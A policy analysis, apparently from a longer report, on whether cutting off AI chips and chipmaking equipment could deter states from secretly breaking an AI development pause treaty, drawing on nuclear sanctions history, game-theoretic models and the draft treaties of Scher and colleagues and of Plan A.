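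Iran is still in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 10 November, *Iran backs nuclear treaty even as hardliners raise prospect of bomb* (Grenada Chronicle, 2026) reported Iran's statement that it had not suspended its commitments. But two weeks later, a member of Iran's parliament said that bills to leave the treaty were already registered there, according to *Парламент Ирана готов срочно оформить выход страны из Договора о нераспространении* (Церковный, 2026).

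The effect of the snapback is hard to isolate because American sanctions had already cut much of Iran's trade since 2018, and the two wars probably influenced Iran's decisions more than the UN measures did. Still, the snapback restored the sanctions in the UN's records without a new vote to impose them, seven years after the United States abandoned the agreement.

### What carries over to AI chips

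Reversing the default would suit a chip penalty. National export laws already work in a similar way, since a company that needs a licence for each sale cannot sell if its government does nothing. The supplier states would not need a Security Council resolution, so a violator's allies could not veto the penalty or block the work of the committee enforcing it.

If the supplier states wanted UN backing, the reverse veto could help even against China. China could not use its veto to save the sanctions relief, because the relief would end unless the Council voted to continue it. But China would first have to accept such a clause, and it could later obstruct enforcement, as it has done for Iran.

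The dispute over who may declare a violation would be almost the same under an AI treaty. In the Iranian case, an international agency had inspected for years and its board had found Iran in non-compliance, but the permanent members still could not agree on whether the penalty was valid. Evidence of a secret training run could be much weaker. Washington's failure in 2020 also suggests that a government accused of wrecking an AI treaty would have trouble using the treaty's penalties. That government could still block chip sales under its own laws, though its allies might be less willing to follow.

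The suppliers' other interests repeatedly weakened the nuclear penalties. The United States restored aid to Pakistan in 1981 because of the Soviet war in Afghanistan, and pressed for India's exemption in 2008 partly because it wanted a counterweight to China. The US decision to let sales of H20 chips to China resume in 2025 fits this pattern.

The best reason to expect a chip cut-off to work better than nuclear sanctions is that chip supply is concentrated. Russia and China can help Iran evade sanctions because they make much of what it wants to buy, including weapons and ordinary machinery, but neither can currently replace TSMC or ASML. A chip cut-off would also leave the violator further behind over time if the coalition kept adding compute, whereas a country's existing bomb stays just as destructive however many its rivals build.

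The most important difference is that the nuclear penalties fell mostly on countries far weaker than the suppliers. In 1998 India's economy was about a twentieth the size of America's at market exchange rates, and Pakistan's and North Korea's were much smaller. China's is now more than 60 percent as large as America's, and China can retaliate by withholding minerals that the suppliers need. If penalties could not make much weaker countries give up nuclear weapons, a chip cut-off is unlikely to make China abandon a programme that its leaders consider vital. The cut-off could still leave China with much less compute than its rivals.

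Against most other violators, the balance of power would resemble that in the nuclear cases. Scher and colleagues think that a coalition led by the United States and China could persuade nearly all other countries to join an AI treaty and suppress dangerous development in the rest. The coalition would have the great powers' usual advantage over smaller countries, and it would also control almost all the world's advanced chips. Scher and colleagues also warn that without worldwide enforcement, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. North Korea depends on Chinese trade, which shows how much China's participation would matter.

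The four cases also make nuclear penalties look less effective than they were, because none involves a government that gave in early. South Korea and Taiwan both abandoned nuclear weapons programmes under American pressure in the 1970s and 1980s. Both relied on the United States for military protection as well as nuclear supplies, so the threat of losing fuel and technology was only part of that pressure.

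## Whether the threat of a cut-off deters cheating

A government deciding whether to cheat has to weigh the benefits of a successful breakout against the consequences of other states finding out. Gan's model of an AI pause, published in November 2026, reduces this choice to a short formula. The formula does not include a cut-off, but adding one is easy and shows how much difference it makes.

### The choice in Gan's model

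Gan considers two countries that agree to stop making their AI more capable while continuing safety research. One is six months ahead of the other, and either can secretly resume development. Gan counts survival as worth 1 to a country and strategic control as worth another 4. The countries split control equally if both pause or both develop. A catastrophe destroys all of this value, and its probability is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one develops and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's total, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

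| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause (*C*) | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the other does not respond in time (*T*) | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race, for instance because one caught the other cheating (*R*) | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It keeps pausing while the other breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Gan chose these numbers as an illustration and says there is no evidence to guide the values of survival and control. Their order is plausible, with cheating successfully better than pausing together, and pausing together better than racing. A country that catches its rival in time will restart its own programme, because racing gives it 1.0 and waiting only 0.6.

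A cheating country gets *T* if it succeeds and *R* if its rival catches it in time. If the probability of timely detection is *p*, cheating is worth (1 − *p*)*T* + *pR* on average. This is no better than complying if

*p* ≥ (*T* − *C*) ÷ (*T* − *R*) = 0.7 ÷ 2.2 = 32%.

Inspectors can therefore deter a country from cheating with only a one-in-three chance of catching it, because cheating gains the country 0.7 if it works and loses it 1.5 if it fails. But a country that cheats anyway at those odds will succeed about two times in three.

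Detection is timely if it falls within the response window. For a cheating follower, Gan takes this window to be the time the follower needs to catch up with the paused leader, minus any time the leader needs to restart. If the leader can restart at once, the window is 12 months at the beginning of the pause. Monitoring that took 31 months on average to find a secret programme would have a 32 percent chance of finding it within those 12 months.

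The window shrinks from 8.6 months after one year of the pause to 5.7 months after two, because both countries keep adding compute that a secret programme could use. Inspectors therefore have to work faster as the pause goes on, which costs more. After 18.9 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than the countries gain from the pause.

### Adding a cut-off

A renewed race is a weak punishment, as Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, recognized. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960) distinguishes measures that restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement from measures that go further. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes his summary of how mere restoration looks to a cheat: "heads you lose, tails we're even". A chip cut-off would go further than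 restoration.

Gan does not model any such penalty, so the calculations with a cut-off below are extensions of the paper and not its results. Suppose that a cut-off costs a violator *d* if its rival catches it in time. Its payoff is then *R* − *d*, and the necessary probability of detection becomes

*p* ≥ (*T* − *C*) ÷ (*T* − *R* + *d*).

If *d* is 1, this is 22 percent. If *d* is 2.2, it is 16 percent, half of what it was without the cut-off.

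Gan's numbers also give a rough idea of how large *d* could be. A violator caught in time still expects half of the control, which is worth 1.2 after allowing for the 40 percent risk of catastrophe. A cut-off that made the violator certain to lose the renewed race would therefore lower its expected payoff by 1.2. To lower it by 2.2, the cut-off would also have to do a lot of other damage, for example to the violator's ordinary AI companies and chip factories.

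The violator will also discount the threat. Suppose a complete cut-off would do it 2.2 units of harm, but it sees only a 60 percent chance that suppliers will impose and maintain the cut-off, and it expects smuggled and home-made chips to offset a quarter of the harm. The expected harm is then 2.2 × 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.99, and inspectors again need a 22 percent chance of catching the violator. If the full harm is 1.2, the same discounts reduce it to 0.54, and inspectors need a 26 percent chance, only modestly below the 32 percent they needed with no cut-off.

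Governments with a stronger penalty might be tempted to save money by monitoring less. With a penalty of 2.2, a 16 percent chance of detection would be just enough to deter a calculating rival. But at that level of monitoring, a rival that cheated anyway, because it misjudged the odds or did not care about the penalty, would go undetected 84 percent of the time. Roberts notes that Iklé expected sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. It would therefore be safer to add the penalty without reducing monitoring.

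If the governments did keep paying for monitoring, the penalty could make the treaty last longer. In Gan's example, the follower's response window has to be at least 6.9 months for the monitoring to be worth its cost. If a cut-off would impose a penalty of 1 on the follower, a window of 4.4 months is enough, and the follower's window stays above that until about month 30. This assumes that the leader's window stays at 12 months, but the leader could also use its growing compute to cheat. In Gan's version where the leader's window shrinks too and 12 months of full-speed progress would be decisive, the pause stops being worthwhile after 12.4 months because the leader has become too hard to deter. Threatening the follower with a cut-off would not extend that time. Supplier states could threaten China much more easily than they could threaten the United States, so this limit would probably apply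 to a treaty between the two.

### When the prize is decisive

A successful breakout is worth only a little more than cooperation in Gan's example. It would be worth far more if it gave the violator a decisive strategic advantage. The second row below represents this by raising *T* to 20 and keeping the other payoffs the same.

| Assumption | Detection needed without a cut-off | With *d* = 1 | With *d* = 2.2 |
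|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's example (*T* = 3.2) | 32% | 22% | 16% |
| *T* = 20, other payoffs unchanged | 92% | 88% | 83% |
| Control worth 25 instead of 4, which also makes *T* = 20 | 63% | 59% | 54% |

A cut-off hardly helps in the second row because only a violator caught in time suffers the penalty. A violator that succeeds ends up 17.5 better off than it was under the treaty, and a penalty of 2.2 does not reduce that gain. To bring the necessary probability of detection back down to 32 percent, the penalty would have to be 36, almost twice the value of the prize. The inspectors could not easily make up the difference either. To have a 92 percent chance of finding a secret programme within 12 months, they would have to find one in less than five months on average, instead of 31.

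If the suppliers imposed the cut-off even when they learned of a breakout too late, it would deter cheating for a small prize much more strongly. In Gan's example, any penalty above 0.7 would then wipe out the profit from cheating, even if nobody ever discovered it in time. But with *T* at 20 and a penalty of 2.2, inspectors would still need an 81 percent chance of timely detection. A state with a decisive advantage could also probably force the suppliers to sell to it again.

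The second row may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that a country can get the larger payoff only through an unopposed breakout. In Gan's formula, control must be worth 25 instead of 4 for *T* to rise to 20. Each country also expects half of that value if both pause or both race, so *C* rises to 11.95 and *R* to 7.3. Cheating is then less tempting relative to complying, and the necessary probability is 63 percent, or 54 percent with a penalty of 2.2.

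The penalty might also grow with the prize. If losing access to chips meant certain defeat in the renewed race, the violator would lose its half of the control, worth 7.5 in the third row. The necessary probability would then fall to 40 percent. A cut-off that mainly hurts trade is therefore a weak deterrent against a state seeking a decisive advantage, but one that would make the state lose the race could still be strong. The suppliers would have to convince the state that its existing chips and domestic factories could not keep it from falling too far behind.

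Faster detection is valuable even without a penalty. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms whose technology becomes more dangerous as they develop it. Once the danger is high enough, both would rather stop together than continue, but each learns only after a delay that the other has stopped. If the delay is long enough, neither may ever stop, but if it is short enough and the firms' payoffs meet some conditions, both always stop eventually. They suggest the model may also apply to states, although governments can restart after stopping and the firms in the model cannot.

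### Whether a cut-off buys time

A cut-off could also slow the violator after the other states caught it, giving them more time to respond.

In Gan's model, the follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods, which Gan calls diffusion. Its own research depends on its compute. Diffusion closes about 11 percent of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower catches up. At the start it accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress. A cut-off may do nothing to stop diffusion, since the follower can learn methods from published papers, former employees or stolen files.

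Gan tests how much various restrictions would delay a follower that needed 12 months to catch up with a paused leader.

| Restriction on the follower from the start of the pause | Time it needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| Growth of its research capacity halved | 13.3 months |
| Speed of its own research cut by a quarter | 13.5 months |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 months |

The second and third rows represent limits on hardware, and the last represents better protection of the leader's methods. The hardware limits are demanding because research speed in the model grows with the square root of compute. Cutting the follower's speed by a quarter means taking away 44 percent of its research compute.

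These restrictions all apply from the first day, but suppliers can only punish a violator after they have caught it. Under Gan's equations, a later cut-off delays the follower less, even though the other states need the time more as the follower gets closer to catching up. If suppliers cut it off six months into its secret programme, it catches up after about 12.9 months instead of 12. If they cut it off after ten months, the delay is only about four days.

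Four weeks could still be useful, because a cut-off that followed early detection could roughly make up for a one-month delay in the leader restarting its own programme. In Gan's example, a delay of that length means the pause stops being worthwhile after 14.8 months instead of 18.9. A two-month delay reduces this to 10.9 months.

These results depend heavily on the share of progress that comes from diffusion, which nobody has measured. Gan infers it from assumptions about how far behind the follower is and how long it would take to catch up. In a simpler version of the model, the share is 94 percent if the follower is four months behind and 58 percent if it is eight months behind. Gan also treats diffusion as independent of compute, but a developer needs chips to test a method it has copied, so the model may understate how much a cut-off would slow the follower.

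If the follower relied entirely on its own research and had as much compute as the leader, losing chips would affect all of its progress. But it would catch up in only 4.4 months, so a cut-off would have even less time to work. For most secret programmes, the threat of a cut-off is likely to matter more than the delay a cut-off would cause.

### Whether the suppliers would carry out the threat

The country that had kept to the treaty might gain from a cut-off. In Gan's example, each extra ten percentage points of control it could expect from the renewed race would be worth 0.24. If depriving the violator of chips raised the compliant country's expected share from 50 to 80 percent, that country would gain 0.72 and might accept losing some chip sales. The Netherlands and South Korea would lose sales too, but they are not competing for this control, so they would act only if they feared the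 violator's AI or if the United States paid or pressed them to.

*Bystander on the Fence* (2026) models this kind of bargaining. One country wants to impose sanctions on another, and both make offers to a third country, the bystander, whose cooperation they need. To inflict the harm it wants, the sanctioning country must credibly offer the bystander at least as much as the target could afford to offer after suffering that harm. Sometimes the sanctioning country does better by making a high offer and being outbid, because the target then has to pay the bystander even more. For example, if Washington offered the Netherlands generous compensation for joining a cut-off, China might have to spend a great deal to keep getting Dutch machines. That expense would also penalize China, though China would still have the machines.

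The number of suppliers also matters. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, argues that countries will punish a defector only if it is in their collective interest. In Barrett's model, countries punish by withdrawing cooperation that had benefited everyone, so the more countries punish, the more they harm themselves. A chip cut-off involves only a few states and falls mainly on one country, so it should be easier to sustain. Barrett mentions a successful treaty with a similar penalty, the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, which restricts trade with non-members.

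The suppliers may also be tempted to forgive the violator. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) questions threats that would hurt the punisher as well as the cheat. Once a player has cheated, both players would gain from overlooking it and cooperating again, and a player who expects this has less reason to fear the punishment. A threat avoids this problem if the punisher does at least as well while punishing as it did while cooperating.

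A cut-off combined with a renewed race fails this test in Gan's example. A pause is worth 2.5 to the country that complied. Even if the cut-off guaranteed that country victory, winning would be worth only 0.6 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 2.2, because racing is costly and dangerous. Both countries would therefore gain from returning to the pause, and the violator could ask for its chips back as part of the deal.

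A quick deal is less likely than this suggests, because the injured country might not trust the violator to keep a second agreement. The violator would also keep whatever it had learned in secret, so a new pause would be worth less to its rival than the old one. Some forgiveness is still desirable, since the threat is meant to stop secret programmes. The danger is that the violator might expect to get its chips back as soon as it apologised.

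*How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about two members who take turns making proposals that the other can veto at a cost. If they can freely adjust their proposals, they may no longer want to carry out the punishment that had restrained them both. Charging a member for changing the prescribed proposal can preserve the threat in some cases.

Farrell and Maskin's answer is to make the cheat cooperate while it is being punished. For AI, that could mean the violator shuts down its secret programme and readmits inspectors but still gets no new chips for some time. The pause would then be back in force, so the violator's rival would lose little by continuing to withhold chips. The chipmakers would still lose sales, so their governments might want to end the punishment sooner.

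The threat of a cut-off is more credible than the threat of a renewed race in one respect, which is that the leader may be unwilling to race. Gan also runs the model with much higher risks, so that racing from the start of the pause leads to catastrophe 80 percent of the time, compared with 2.3 percent after a three-year pause. For about the first six months, the leader would rather let the follower break out than join such a race. Its threat to restart is then empty, and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. Scher and colleagues foresee a similar dilemma, in which leaders must weigh the risk that a rival has a secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and developing superintelligence themselves.

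Suppliers could cut off the violator's chips without joining the race. If this were the only punishment, a violator caught in time would get *T* − *d*, and inspectors would need a detection probability of (*T* − *C*) ÷ *d*. With the payoffs of Gan's main example, that probability is 70 percent if *d* is 1 and 32 percent if *d* is 2.2. If *d* is below 0.7, no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. A high *d* is also harder to achieve in this case, because a violator falls behind mainly when its rivals keep adding compute and using it.

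### False accusations

Gan assumes that inspectors never accuse an honest country. Lippitz and Strait (1989), in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, drop this assumption. Working at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, they analysed inspections for a nuclear arms treaty. They reason that a country complies only if complying is worth more to it than cheating, given the chance of being caught if it cheats and the chance of being falsely accused if it complies. They rank a false accusation as the worst outcome for the inspected country.

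Combining their condition with Gan's payoffs shows what a cut-off would do. Let *f* be the probability that an honest country is wrongly accused and suffers the same race and cut-off as a real violator. The necessary probability of detecting real cheating is then

*p* ≥ (*T* − *C* + *f* × (*C* − *R* + *d*)) ÷ (*T* − *R* + *d*).

The table compares a treaty without false accusations with one in which *f* is 10 percent. The last column gives the follower's net gain from joining at the start of the pause, assuming that only the follower faces a cut-off and that both countries pay for enough monitoring to deter the leader.

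| Cost of a cut-off (*d*) | Detection needed, no false accusations | Detection needed, 10% false accusations | Follower's net gain from joining, 10% false accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 39% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 22% | 30% | 0.15 |
| 2.2 | 16% | 24% | 0.03 |

The cut-off still discourages cheating, but it also makes the treaty less attractive to join. With a penalty of 2.2, an honest follower gains almost nothing from the treaty because it faces a one-in-ten chance of an undeserved cut-off. A government in China's position might reasonably refuse to sign.

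The suppliers could reduce this problem by demanding stronger evidence. Lippitz and Strait point out that a higher standard of proof leads to fewer false accusations but catches fewer violations. The suppliers can accept that tradeoff if the penalty is severe, because they then don't have to punish as many violations to deter cheating. With *d* at 1 and no false accusations, they could fail to punish almost four out of five violations in time and still deter cheating.

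Evidence that satisfies one government may not satisfy others. In the "Yellow Rain" affair of the 1980s, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. According to Roberts, the administration's failure to prove this led many American allies to conclude that they could not trust American evidence. Roberts adds that some governments must find it more convenient to dispute evidence than to join in a punishment, so better proof might not persuade them.

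*Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) studies how a coalition's voting rule affects the credibility of its threats and the risk of escalation. To apply this to a cut-off, suppose that each supplier government has an 80 percent chance of believing a true accusation and a 10 percent chance of believing a false one, and that each judges independently. If two governments have to agree, they will punish 64 percent of real violations and 1 percent of false ones. If five have to agree, they will punish only 33 percent of real violations and almost none of the false ones. In practice, governments would share intelligence and influence one another, so the difference between the two rules would be smaller. A ban on chips alone, which needs fewer governments than one that includes equipment, would still be the more credible threat, but it would give an honest country less protection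 against being punished by mistake.

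## Treaty terms that keep the penalty usable

A government that joins an AI treaty will expect chips in return, and supplier states can later punish a violation by stopping deliveries. But the government keeps the chips already delivered, so a larger reward for joining would leave a violator better equipped.

Drafters can limit what members receive, or they can ensure that delivered chips stop working for a violator. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues relies mainly on limits. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in 2026, lets compute grow but provides for destroying it if the deal breaks down.

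### What members may buy

The draft gives AI chip sales between members a presumption of approval, and If Anyone Builds It presents this access as a reason to join. Members must give 14 days' notice before moving chips and update a register of their clusters at least every 90 days. Supplier states would therefore know the declared size of a violator's stock when the treaty collapsed, though these rules would not shrink it. The draft does not limit how many chips one member may hold.

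The treaty controls chipmaking equipment more strictly than chips, because a factory outlasts the chips it makes. Every transfer of equipment for making AI chips needs consensus in an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The Council must consider whether the buyer might divert the equipment or withdraw from the treaty.

Under the consensus rule, the United States could block new machines for SMIC, and China could block new machines for TSMC's plants in Arizona. China has no such power over American chip production today, so the rule might make the treaty more attractive to Beijing and less attractive to Washington.

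The draft's supply article does not mention servicing or spare parts, although ending ASML's servicing is probably the most useful threat the suppliers still have against China. The article also lets members trade freely in equipment for making other advanced chips. A DUV machine that prints phone processors can also print AI processors, so the article's effect would depend heavily on the detailed list of machines, which the draft leaves to an annex.

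Under the treaty, suppliers apply a presumption of denial to sales of chips and equipment to non-members. This would automatically cover a member that left, but only while the treaty still bound the suppliers. To keep the same default after the treaty collapsed, each supplier state would have to put it into its own export law while the treaty was in force. That law could, for example, cancel all licences for any country that expelled inspectors from its data centres. Governments would find it much easier to agree that an expulsion had happened than that a secret training run had.

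Taiwan needs special treatment because, if it counted as a non-member, the presumption of denial would cover the machines that TSMC buys from ASML. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections, as it does for nuclear material although it doesn't belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The Executive Council may also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, leaving room to replace old chips and expand modestly. A cap would reduce the number of chips a violator could use to attempt a breakout, but it would also make a cut-off milder. If a cap let a member's compute grow by 10 percent a year and 15 percent of its chips failed each year, a violator would have 23 percent less compute a year after a cut-off than if it had complied. If there were no cap and its compute had been doubling every nine months, it would have 66 percent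 less. After two years, the loss would be 40 percent with the cap and 89 percent without it.

The coalition could drop the cap once the treaty collapsed. But its chipmakers would have built factories for a smaller market, so the coalition would need time to outgrow the violator.

### Leaving the agreement

A member must give 12 months' notice before withdrawing. During that year, it must remove its monitored clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment from its territory or make them permanently inoperable, while inspectors from other members watch. A state that complied would leave with almost no hardware for training a forbidden model.

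The notice period has precedents in the Outer Space Treaty, which requires a year, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires 90 days. Scher and colleagues admit that the duty to give up hardware goes beyond what they readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses. They also acknowledge that exit barriers are hard to enforce, citing North Korea.

These terms could also burden the injured state rather than the violator. If Anyone Builds It's *Article XV*, a parallel version of the clause, describes how the treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended. The United States accused Russia of violations and formally withdrew in 2019, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the treaty's limits. Under the draft's exit terms, an injured state that withdrew would have to wait a year and disable its own chips, while a violator that stayed in could keep its chips for the time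 being. The Executive Council could order the violator to surrender hardware, but the Council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block an order against itself. Drafters could reduce this problem by requiring a state to remove hardware when it expels inspectors as well as when it withdraws.

The United States is also unlikely to accept the clause as written. Most of the world's AI compute is there, and an American president could withdraw only by disabling that compute. The clause ultimately depends on the threat of force. The draft allows members to sabotage or bomb the AI facilities of a state that has left if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

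### Chips that stop working after a breach

Scher and colleagues list several stronger measures that they left out of the draft. One is a hardware lock like the offline licensing CNAS described, except that several parties would have to keep renewing each chip's licence. A cut-off would then stop the violator from using its newest chips, as well as ending future deliveries.

Short licences restrict a violator much better than long ones. At the speed the draft assumes, 100,000 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a month, half of what it took to train Grok 4, and about 9 × 10²⁴ in a day, still nine times the draft's ceiling for a training run. But short licences also make honest members more vulnerable to accidents. With daily licences, a lost connection could shut down a country's AI services by the next day.

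Locks that a government could trust do not yet exist. In 2024, Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that secure controls on chips would take two to five years to develop, and in 2025 Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since then. Replacing unlocked chips with new ones might take four more years, though according to the draft, engineers could retrofit old chips in one or two. Even this estimate may be too optimistic for a cut-off, because it assumes that an owner would tamper in secret to avoid serious consequences. After the treaty collapsed, the violator would no longer have a reason to hide and could open the chips in its own laboratories.

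The equipment for monitoring data centres, whose task is easier because inspectors can guard it, was not ready in 2026 either. In July, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* put it one to two years away. Friedman is more pessimistic in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, noting that by the AI Futures Project's own assessment, core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring had not started or was not on track.

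Mutual off-switches would let the United States and China each permanently disable the other's clusters. They would work faster than an expiring licence if the signal arrived, but a violator could disconnect its data centres before its rival had any warning. A licensed chip avoids this problem because it stops working when it no longer receives renewals. Off-switches would need the same tamper-resistant hardware as licences, and each country would have to be able to trigger them without the other's consent. The draft already lets inspectors use chips that the Executive Council can disable remotely, but in a dispute between the two founding members, the accused could veto the order.

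A great power would have good reason to refuse a switch that its rival could use alone. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, points out that a country could use the switch for purposes other than stopping dangerous AI. If the American economy came to depend on AI chips more than China's did, China might gain by shutting down both countries' clusters. China might also fear that an unstable American president would use the switch on impulse. Radar can detect a rival's missile launch, but to judge whether an AI project had become dangerous, governments would have to rely on experts, who often disagree. Both countries would also have to worry that hackers might find the switch.

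Putting clusters in third countries requires no new chip technology. The host could cut their power or seize them, and the violator would not have the chips in its own laboratories, where it could try to remove a lock. Chinese companies already rent much of their compute abroad, but governments would be much more reluctant to put military or intelligence work in a foreign building, where the host might copy it or give in to pressure from a rival. The supplier states would also depend on one more government to carry out the penalty.

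### Plan A's terms for a breakdown

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Under the plan, the United States and China agree to prevent AI systems from rapidly improving their successors, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two countries jointly control the supply of new chips by telling designers and factories to sell only to licensed customers and by placing auditors in the factories.

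Unlike the draft by Scher and colleagues, Plan A encourages both countries to keep building data centres. It argues that states can guard chips more easily than algorithms, and that developers with plenty of compute can use safer but less efficient methods.

All this compute would make the deal's collapse more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that the world's compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. On the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes a runaway advance about five times as fast, the advance after a collapse in 2033 would be 25 times as fast as without the deal, and after a collapse in 2040 about 600 times as fast. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking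 down or seriously degrading within ten years.

Plan A tries to return both countries to roughly the compute they had before the deal if it fails. American data centres built after the deal would be in Mongolia, and Chinese ones in Canada. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep running, as Forethought describes. If the deal failed, the rival could stop the messages and destroy the data centres, or the owners could destroy them as they left. Each country would keep an agreed reserve of compute at home, in proportion to the balance before the deal.

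The data centres are deliberately placed where their owners would find them hard to defend. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that placing them farther from the rival could lead to a war over who controlled them. One country might also keep control of its own, or both might leave the compute intact because destroying it would cost too much. Kyle Corbitt doubts that voters in Canada would let China build thousands of data centres there, but Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, does not consider this an especially hard problem if the economic terms are good.

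Destroying compute would eliminate the chips that a violator keeps after a cut-off, but Forethought doubts that either country would go through with it. The injured country would lose its own new data centres too, and days of hesitation could give the violator time to finish its models or copy them elsewhere. To prevent the violator from rebuilding quickly, the two countries would also have to destroy each other's new chip factories and robot industries, which by then could make up most of both economies.

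The balance of power gives China a further reason to hesitate. In the scenario, the United States has 35 percent of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20 percent, but the United States holds 80 percent of the reserves and China only 8 percent. If China punished an American breach by destroying both countries' new data centres, its compute would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth. Plan A's penalty therefore deters China much more strongly than it deters the United States.

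Forethought suggests that governments could make the threat more credible by letting reliable AI systems bomb data centres automatically when they detect a violation. A false alarm could then start a war before anyone had checked it. Forethought also proposes building no AI chips or factories at first and letting AI advance slowly through better software. This would leave less compute for a race if the deal collapsed, much as the draft's production cap would.

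The critique of Plan A also objects that it has no agreed procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. In a reply, a member of the Plan A team wrote that the team had debated how much structure to impose, and that even a loosely structured deal would improve on the status quo. A chip cut-off could provide some of the missing steps. Suppliers could suspend deliveries while inspectors investigated, and let the violator's licences lapse if it expelled the inspectors, with destruction reserved for a confirmed breakout. The early steps would harm the injured country far less than losing its own data centres, so it would be more likely to take them.

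In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo, who leads the project, presents the off-switches and foreign sites as measures governments could use together or separately. He and his coauthors put the probability that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent.

### Terms for an importer and for China

An importer that makes no AI chips might need 100,000 H100-equivalents for its companies and public services. The treaty could let it buy all of them, or let it buy 10,000 and guarantee it the right to rent the other 90,000 in supplier states.

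| Terms for the importer | Compute left once rented access ends | Time to match Grok 4's training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Buys all 100,000 | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 58 days |
| Buys 10,000 and rents 90,000 | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1.6 years |

Renting is better for the suppliers. The importer gets the same amount of compute while it complies, but loses nine-tenths of it within days of a cut-off. It could own a larger share once chips with reliable licences were available. These terms also suit the technology of 2026, because a cloud provider can close an account without special hardware.

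The importer would give up a good deal of security, since a false accusation could shut down much of its economy's AI services. The treaty could offer some protection by requiring two supplier governments to agree before providers close its accounts. It could also guarantee that hospitals and other essential services keep access to existing models run by the providers. The importer might still insist on owning the chips it uses for defence, so the 10,000 would have to cover those.

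China is a harder case because it already has many chips and can make more. Suppose it starts with 1.8 million H100-equivalents, the suppliers deliver another million at the end of each of the next three years, and the treaty then collapses. The table assumes that 15 percent of chips fail each year and that China devotes all its remaining chips to one training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the size Belfield thought developers could reach by 2030.

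| Where the delivered chips are | Compute left after the cut-off | Time for the run if China makes no chips | Time if it makes 1 million H100-equivalents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| In China, without locks | 3.7 million | 2 years | 1.6 years |
| In third countries | 1.1 million | 17 years | 3 years |

If the delivered chips were kept abroad, a cutoff would immediately remove 70 percent of China's compute. But most of the resulting delay would disappear if China could make a million H100-equivalents a year. Epoch AI expects Huawei to reach that rate with Chinese memory in 2028. In China's case, terms on chipmaking equipment therefore matter at least as much as terms on chips.

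The suppliers should prefer to offer China the use of finished chips in third countries, and refuse it the machines for making processors and high-bandwidth memory. They could keep servicing the DUV machines China already has under contracts that lapse every three months unless both sides renew them. Their export laws would need to cover repairs as well as parts, which most allied laws do not yet do. A cut-off would then end China's access to the foreign compute immediately and start to reduce its chip production within about a year.

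China might well refuse these terms, which would make it more dependent on American goodwill. It has already held back purchases of H200s that the United States had approved. The United States could make the offer fairer by putting some of its own new clusters in third countries under the same conditions, and by letting China veto new equipment for American factories. Either concession would give China a way to punish an American breach.

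If China insisted on keeping the delivered chips at home, the suppliers could limit sales to replacements for chips that failed. That would be about 270,000 H100-equivalents a year for a stock of 1.8 million, and less if Chinese factories made some of the replacements. China's stock would not grow under the treaty, but China would gain little from joining and so would have little to lose by cheating.
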